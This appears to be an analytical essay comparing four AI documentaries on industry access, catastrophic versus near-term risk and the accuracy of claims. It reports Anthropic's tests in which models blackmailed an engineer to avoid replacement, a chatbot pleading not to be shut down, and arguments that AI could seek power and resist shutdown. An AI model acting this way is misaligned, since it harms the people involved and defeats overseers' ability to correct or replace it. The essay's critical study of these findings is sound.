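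Other parts of the rebuttal are weaker. Facebook says it removed over 22 million posts containing hate speech in the second quarter of 2020 and found more than 94% of them before anyone reported them. But that percentage covers only the posts it removed, not the hate speech that stayed up. Facebook also says it doesn't sell personal information, but this doesn't address Lanier's complaint about changes in people's behaviour. *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media* (Barnet and Bossio, 2020) calls the company's response misleading and the film's account of how platforms harvest data fairly accurate.

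| Film | Leading industry interviewees | Position at the time | Ties that bear on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Elon Musk, Shivon Zilis | Head of Tesla and SpaceX; director at OpenAI, according to Vice | Musk paid for the free opening weekend |
| *iHuman* | Ilya Sutskever, Jürgen Schmidhuber | OpenAI's chief scientist; AI researcher | Public broadcasters co-produced the film |
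| *The Social Dilemma* | Tristan Harris, Justin Rosenstein, Tim Kendall | Former employees of technology companies | Harris campaigns on the subject; Netflix also uses recommendation algorithms |
| *The AI Doc* | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Harris and Raskin helped to start the project |

### Does access bring accountability?

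The argument for seeking out chief executives, even if that requires some politeness, has four premises: the people who make the decisions agree to talk, the interviewer asks about those decisions, the public learns something new from the answers or evasions, and somebody with power over the companies acts on what the public has learned.

*The AI Doc* has fairly good access, with interviews from three of the five people Roher wanted most. But executives choose their interviewers. Altman ignored months of emails and phone calls from another director, Adam Bhala Lough, whose previous project, *Telemarketers*, exposed a crooked industry. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Altman accepted Roher and not Lough, though he would have good reason to prefer a worried new father who promised to hear every side. Declining an interview also has few consequences for executives. Silverstein calls the absence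 of Musk and Zuckerberg conspicuous but says the film doesn't dwell on it.

The second premise is the weakest. In an exchange that drew laughs and gasps at the premiere, Altman says, "No, I’m not scared. I’m expecting in March." A question about fatherhood invites an answer about feelings, which Altman gives. He would seem equally calm whether AI was safe or he was overconfident, so viewers can learn almost nothing from his calm about which is true. Questions about decisions are harder to answer with a feeling. For example, an interviewer can ask which test result would make OpenAI hold back a finished model, and who could overrule Altman if he wanted to release it anyway.

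Vice made a similar complaint about Paine. In the film, Rana el Kaliouby, who ran a company developing emotion-recognition software, teaches first-graders how it works by having them smile and frown at a camera. Vice says the film never mentions that the company was developing the software to target advertising more effectively. Sean Gourley, the chief executive of Primer, explains how AI will put millions of people out of work. Paine doesn't ask about Gourley's own part in this, although Primer's first customers included Walmart and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm. The film closes with a caption about how few regulations the industry has, and Vice wonders why Paine didn't ask the industry leaders he had assembled how regulation could work.

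Vice also objected that Paine's interviewees treated the future of AI as inevitable and never had to explain why. Amodei does much the same in *The AI Doc*. "This train isn’t going to stop," he tells Roher, adding that anyone who steps in front of it will get squished. The obvious follow-up is why he is helping to advance AI. Amodei could reply that if a careful company stopped, less careful ones would carry on. That is a serious argument for staying in the race, but it doesn't show that governments, or the companies acting together, couldn't slow everyone down. Harris made this point on Democracy Now! in October, saying that the race changes once competitors fear everybody losing more than they fear losing to each other. Both men appear in the film, so Roher was well placed to put Harris's argument to Amodei.

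The interviews still put two useful statements on the record, where journalists and legislators can quote them. Amodei's remark excuses him, but it also gives lawmakers a reason not to count on companies to restrain themselves, and it carries more weight from the head of a frontier lab than from a campaigner. Altman concedes that today's children will "never be smarter than AI", a striking thing to say about his own product. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* says the film "doesn't really shed new light" and recommends Karen Hao's book about OpenAI instead. Viewers who already follow the industry will probably agree, but Tremper was making the film for people who knew nothing about AI, and for many of them Amodei's answer would be news.

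Roher was much harsher after the interviews. He told Toronto Life that Altman was the scariest of the executives and "extraordinarily good at acting human", and called his views on how companies are releasing AI "insufficient". He told Vanity Fair that everything Altman says and does is calculated. He also compared the chief executives to "mean girls gossiping in the cafeteria", because Amodei talks about the AI industry as if it were a high school. He said a "Ponzi scheme" was propping up the AI economy.

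Judging by these comments, the director is hardly beholden to the labs, but his independence from Harris is less clear. Four days before the film opened, the Center for Humane Technology released a podcast episode with three of the producers and described their work as "groundbreaking".

Roher's remarks are poor scrutiny, though. Most are about character, and he admits he is being unfair when he wonders whether Amodei seems less grounded because he has no children. Roher offers evidence of hype, but not of a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The useful remarks are his doubts about how companies release AI, and they would have been most useful in the interview, where Altman would have had to respond. TheWrap's critic says that inviting viewers to work everything out themselves is "a very polite way to abdicate responsibility". That seems too harsh on a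 film for beginners, but Roher had a judgment of Altman that could have helped them.

The last premise depends on people outside the film. A documentary can embarrass an executive but, unlike a court or a legislature, can't compel one to answer. Among the four films, the clearest case of a company explaining itself in public is Facebook's rebuttal to Orlowski's film, which interviewed mostly former employees. Facebook probably responded because the film made a specific accusation to a very large audience. Access is still useful, because Facebook chose which accusations to answer and nobody could interrupt. An interviewer who put the same accusation to a current executive in person would have done better than either Orlowski or Roher.

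### Two films without the chief executives

*The AI Doc* was one of two documentaries about AI at Sundance in 2026. The other, Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, does not feature the labs' chief executives. Sundance Institute's *Beyond the Hype* records that Veatch later joined Roher, Tyrell and Kwan on a panel about AI. A director who doesn't need the labs' cooperation has no reason to soften questions to keep it, but also can't get new answers from the people who run the labs.

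Adam Bhala Lough's *Deepfaking Sam Altman* is about his failure to get answers from Altman. In Flood Magazine's *An Interview with (the Real) Adam Bhala Lough*, he said he started with Altman because Altman is "basically the guy who's ferrying us into the future", and that either nobody was asking Altman hard questions or he was dodging them. When Altman didn't reply, Lough commissioned an engineer in India to build an imitation of him. He took the idea from OpenAI, which in May 2024 had released a chatbot that sounded like Scarlett Johansson after she refused to lend it her voice. Lawyers warned Lough of the risks, but he thought OpenAI's treatment of Johansson entitled him to do the same to Altman.

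Lough told the magazine Documentary that the video looked more like a video-game character than the real man, but he thought the language model and the cloned voice were fantastic. The Sam Bot becomes the film's main character, and when Lough considers switching it off permanently, it responds with a plea not to, for the sake of "the greater good".

This scene is evidence of how a chatbot can behave when asked to play a part, but not of what Altman believes. Viewers might easily forget that because the bot, according to Liedtke, captures his thoughtful, almost soothing way of talking. Roher's film has the advantage here, since even a rehearsed answer from Altman commits him to something. The journalist Kara Swisher also suggests in Lough's film that Lough is aiming some of his questions at the wrong man, as other technology leaders are worse. Lough eventually gave the bot to Altman and doesn't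 know what became of it.

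## Catastrophic risk and near-term harm

All four films cover both the harm AI already does and the much worse harm it might do later. The two categories overlap, because "catastrophic" describes how severe a harm is and "near-term" describes how soon it happens.

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision, pose both near-term and catastrophic risks. More than 80 countries operated drones when Paine made *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), and the American armed forces had over ten thousand, according to The Film Collaborative's dialogue list for the film. Those drones had remote pilots, but Stuart Russell says in the film that connecting a drone's camera to an AI system is "a very easy step" towards removing the pilot. An attacker could then launch as many drones as it could afford without finding a pilot for each. A single drone killing the wrong person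 is a near-term harm, but the same software could run a million drones attacking a city, which would be a catastrophe.

The important question about mass surveillance is how long it lasts. *iHuman* describes Xinjiang, in north-western China, where 13 million Turkic Muslims live among facial-recognition cameras, checkpoints and body scanners. A predictive policing program there produces lists of people for political re-education, according to Piroddi's published transcript, *iHuman (2019)*. That harm was already happening in 2019. In the same film, Ilya Sutskever fears that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". Dictatorships have often fallen because people organised in secret or officials changed sides, and a government that could spot every opponent early might prevent both. If it did, some people would still be in control, but everyone else would have permanently lost control.

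### What each film warns of

In the best-known prediction in Paine's film, Elon Musk says that one company or a small group could take over the world if it developed a "god-like" superintelligence. He adds that a human tyrant eventually dies, but an AI would be "an immortal dictator". Musk concludes that many people should have access to AI and that humans should merge with it. His argument does not distinguish between people using AI to seize power and an AI holding power itself. Spreading the technology widely could help stop people from seizing power, but it would do little to stop an AI from doing so and might make the AI harder to switch off.

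The film's near-term warnings include job losses. The writer James Barrat says that America's four million professional drivers will be unemployed "soon", along with seven million people who do data entry. Paine also covers the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of stock-market value vanished in minutes. A longer passage concerns Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. The screenwriter Jonathan Nolan qualifies his account of its part in Brexit and Donald Trump's election with "if we believe the hype". Paine is less careful in the editing, cutting from the company's chief executive, who boasts that one of the two remaining candidates is using its methods, to Trump being sworn in.

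Paine's interviewees use the idea of a badly chosen goal to connect the present to the future. Russell imagines telling a machine to cure cancer and finding that its method conflicts with other things people care about. Musk compares humanity to an anthill that road builders destroy because it is in the way, not because they hate ants. The psychologist Michal Kosinski says much the same about Facebook's news feed, whose AI was told to keep users engaged and did so partly with false stories. This connection makes the distant danger easier to understand. But Facebook's engineers can change the feed's goal, whereas the catastrophic scenario requires a machine that can stop its engineers from doing so.

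Mowshowitz reports that in *The AI Doc*, Jeffrey Ladish, who studies dangerous AI behaviour at Palisade Research, compares people to ants in the path of a highway. Sutskever makes almost the same comparison in *iHuman*. He says people are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities, and he expects a fully autonomous AGI to treat people that way by default. The comparison shows only that a powerful AI could destroy us without malice. Whether it would depends on what goals developers manage to give it. Sutskever worries that natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first, and that developers racing to build AGI would have less time to make it care about people. He therefore wants several countries to build it together.

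Much of the rest of *iHuman* concerns police and governments. One interviewee explains how predictive policing can reinforce bias. American police stop Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, so the records show more crime in their neighbourhoods. The algorithm sends officers back there, and the arrests they make are added to the data. Kosinski, who also appears in *iHuman*, says software can tell gay men from straight men by their faces more accurately than people can. His critics compare this to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Even if they are right, the software could be dangerous, because a government that persecutes gay people might act on the software's mistakes.

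Schei connects these subjects through power. In her film, a few companies and governments control AI, and it magnifies whatever they want. This explanation fits surveillance and weapons well. It fits less well with Sutskever's highway analogy or the policing loop, which requires only a spreadsheet and bad records.

Interviewees in *The Social Dilemma* talk about the end of civilisation, though the film has no superhuman machine. Harris says technology brings out "the worst in society", and that this is the existential threat. In the transcript at Scraps from the Loft, the argument begins with recommendation software that learns which videos hold people's attention. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, says polarising material does this extremely well. People then see different facts and stop trusting one another, and a society that can't agree on what is true can't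 deal with its other problems. Jaron Lanier says that after another 20 years of this, we would probably fail to meet the challenge of climate change and degrade the world's democracies, and that we probably "don't survive". Tim Kendall says his biggest short-term worry is civil war.

The first steps of this argument have the best support, and each later step depends on more than software. Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, complains that the film asserts causation as fact and ignores other explanations. Justin Rosenstein himself offers one when he says that cable television has the same problem. The film's worst example is Myanmar, where Facebook came preloaded on many phones. The human rights researcher Cynthia Wong says the military used Facebook to help incite mass killings of Rohingya Muslims, 700,000 of whom fled. Soldiers committed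 those crimes, but the example shows that fairly simple software can already do enormous harm.

Roher's film has the most extreme forecast. When he asks whether AI will lead to the collapse of humanity, Eliezer Yudkowsky answers, "Not the collapse. The abrupt extermination," as quoted in Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI*. Ladish explains the reasoning behind such fears. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, and a machine can't fetch the coffee once it's switched off, so an AI could seek power and resist shutdown even if domination isn't its goal. Mowshowitz found the case strong, although he can't remember hearing the word "alignment", the field's term for making AI's goals match people's.

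The film covers the more familiar harms after the optimists have spoken. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, appear in a part about deepfakes, inequality, and electricity and water use. The film also includes parents who blame chatbots for their children's suicides, and software that makes fake nude pictures of real people. According to Mowshowitz, it doesn't examine any of the specific claims in Bender and Gebru's part. Roher and Tyrell then turn to the race between companies, which lets them attribute both the near-term and the later disasters to the same cause.

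Harris's remark about friends who think "their kids won't see high school" is hard to place in either category. Wired's reviewer took it to mean that schooling would collapse. Tallerico thought these people feared for their children's lives, and the Nonfics reviewer also read the line as a forecast of extinction. It sounds like a reference to death because it comes so near Yudkowsky's answer. AI could plausibly disrupt schools within a decade, but the death of every child in that time would require an extraordinary chain of events. Harris was reporting other people's belief, so Roher could have asked what they meant and why they thought it.

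| Film | Catastrophic risk | Near-term harm | What joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | An immortal AI dictator; mass killing by autonomous weapons | Job losses, the flash crash, profiling of voters | Machines pursue a goal and ignore everything else |
| *iHuman* | AGI that disregards people; permanent dictatorship | Biased policing, facial recognition, repression in Xinjiang | A few companies and governments control AI |
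| *The Social Dilemma* | Societies too divided to survive their problems | Polarisation, conspiracy theories, incitement in Myanmar | Companies profit from attention |
| *The AI Doc* | Extermination by a superhuman AI | Suicides, deepfake abuse, inequality, strain on water and power | Companies race each other |

### Three claims in *The AI Doc*

Weiss-Blatt accuses the film of presenting three false or misleading claims as facts. In the first, Ladish describes an AI that blackmailed an employee, and Roher asks whether anybody had taught it to. Techdirt quotes Ladish's reply, "No, it learned to do that on its own."

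The behaviour came from tests in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to emails. These implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair, according to the passage Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*.

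Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in 2025. According to the summary in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, each model worked for a fictional company, had a harmless business goal, and could read sensitive information and send emails on its own. The researchers either threatened to replace the model or made its goal conflict with the company's new direction. Models from every developer sometimes turned against the company when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach the goal. A chart in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* shows a 96% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4.

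Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting this result. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) adds that AI safety researchers have an incentive to find danger, because a finding that AI is just computing equipment run by people wouldn't make the front page. Both points are good reasons not to treat 96% as the chance that an office assistant will blackmail someone, but they don't show that the behaviour was fake. Engineers crash cars on purpose to learn how they fail, and a company about to give an AI access to its email would want to know about this failure.

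Ladish's answer is therefore true in a narrow sense. The researchers supplied the secret and removed the alternatives, but they didn't tell the model to use blackmail, and Anthropic says the models acknowledged the ethical objections before going ahead. Viewers also needed to hear about the set-up. Splice Today's *Will AI Destroy or Save the World* correctly describes the episode as a simulated exercise, but Tallerico recalls "the A.I. that decided to blackmail to keep itself alive" and doesn't mention a test.

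The second claim comes from Connor Leahy, who tells Roher that there is "more regulation on selling a sandwich to the public" than on developing AI. Paine's 2018 film made a similar claim in a card at the end, which described AI as a multi-billion-dollar industry "with almost no regulations". Weiss-Blatt replies that AI companies must obey laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy, employment and much else. She quotes Lina Khan, who said as head of the Federal Trade Commission that "AI is covered by existing laws."

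Taken literally, Leahy's claim is wrong, and it was more wrong by the end of 2026 than Paine's had been in 2018. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents. The best defence of Leahy is that he was talking about permission. A sandwich shop usually needs a permit before it opens, and an inspector can close it, but neither law requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a model. Khan's laws mostly apply after AI has harmed somebody, which is adequate for a biased hiring tool but useless against extinction. Leahy's case would have been stronger if he had argued this instead of counting regulations.

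The third claim is Karen Hao's, that data centres put people "literally at risk, potentially of running out of drinking water." Weiss-Blatt responds that Hao had to correct her book *Empire of AI* because an important figure for water use was wrong by a factor of 4,500. She also cites the *Washington Post* on Maricopa County, a dry part of Arizona, where data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year, or 0.1% of the county's total, while golf courses used 29 billion.

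An error that large is a good reason to distrust the book's figure, but it doesn't settle Hao's claim in the film about a possible danger to some people's water supply. A county's average can hide a town with a small reservoir and one very heavy water user. Weiss-Blatt's point that most of the water returns to its source is less reassuring where cooling systems work by evaporation, since that water leaves the local supply. Even so, Weiss-Blatt's evidence makes drinking water look like a local planning problem in a few places. Roher needed to check this claim more than the other two, and a film that raises the prospect of people running out of water should name one of those places.

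### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Many critics of AI companies think warnings about extinction help the companies. They argue that a company that warns about a godlike machine makes its product sound impressive and draws the limited attention of politicians and journalists to harms that have not happened yet. Governments then, they say, accept promises about the future and neglect people whom AI has already hurt.

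AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* offers an example from the European Commission, whose earlier lists of AI risks, including those from 2021, didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that big American companies had designed, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* makes the related argument that employers use the threat of replacement by AI to impose lower pay and heavier workloads. It adds that some employers that claimed to have replaced their workers later quietly rehired them.

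The European sequence is suggestive but doesn't prove causation, since von der Leyen could have wanted weaker rules for economic reasons regardless of what anyone said about extinction. The people who warn most loudly are also awkward allies for the industry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a guide for viewers of *The AI Doc* that calls for an international ban on developing AI smarter than people, which would benefit no frontier lab. The argument about work is stronger, because an exaggerated forecast can reduce a worker's pay whether or not the forecaster was sincere.

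The argument also applies to the film itself. Every minute Roher spends on extermination is one he can't spend on a teenager whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her. Mowshowitz's response shows how a viewer can rank these harms. He accepts the section with Bender and Gebru because the film has already covered extinction, and he calls some of the section's concerns "boogeymen". By contrast, the panel after Dartmouth's screening moved from predictions to present choices, though we can't infer from one panel what most viewers did.

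People who worry about both kinds of danger reply that the two have the same causes. Tristan Harris blames competition. Sam Harris's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future (Ep. 469)* covers the lessons of *The Social Dilemma* alongside the race between AI labs, subjects that Tristan Harris sees as closely related. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to release a chatbot before learning how it responds to suicidal teenagers, and would have the same reason to release a far more capable system too early.

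MIRI's guide points out that developers "grow" a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs look right, and that they can't fully explain what it has learned. According to MIRI, this is why chatbots have induced psychosis and coached people in suicide, and why nobody could rely on a superintelligent one. If that is right, the parents' testimony in Roher's film is early evidence about the larger danger, and cutting it short weakened both halves of the film.

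This reply fits chatbots well. It fits biased policing less well, because that comes from bad arrest records, and deepfake abuse less well, because the software does exactly what its user wants. Even harms with a common cause may need different remedies. Stricter testing before release would probably have protected some of the people whom chatbots have harmed, but MIRI says that even excellent testing would leave the world in extreme danger, because a test can't show how a much more capable system will behave. A ban on superintelligence would not stop existing "nudify" apps. Campaigners who agree on much of the diagnosis therefore still have to choose which law to ask for first.

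MIRI also compares AI with spaceflight. NASA accepts at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a launch, while Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%. The ratio between the two figures isn't meaningful, because NASA's comes from engineering analysis and Amodei's is a personal judgment. The comparison is still damning, because Amodei continues to build the technology despite believing his own estimate.

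### What has happened since

Some of the predictions with a time frame have failed. Musk said in 2018, "We have five years," but superintelligence had not arrived by 2023. Barrat expected drivers to lose their jobs soon, but most are still driving. David Ferrucci came closer when he predicted that within three to five years a computer could learn to understand. ChatGPT came out four and a half years after the film, though people still argue about whether it understands anything.

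The warnings about abuse have proved the most accurate. *iHuman* mentioned in 2019 that people were using deepfakes to put women's faces on pornographic videos. By 2026 this was common enough for Roher to include it as an established harm. Paine's film described Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users turned racist within a day. MIRI's guide describes a more recent case, in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and the company tried one patch after another until the behaviour stopped.
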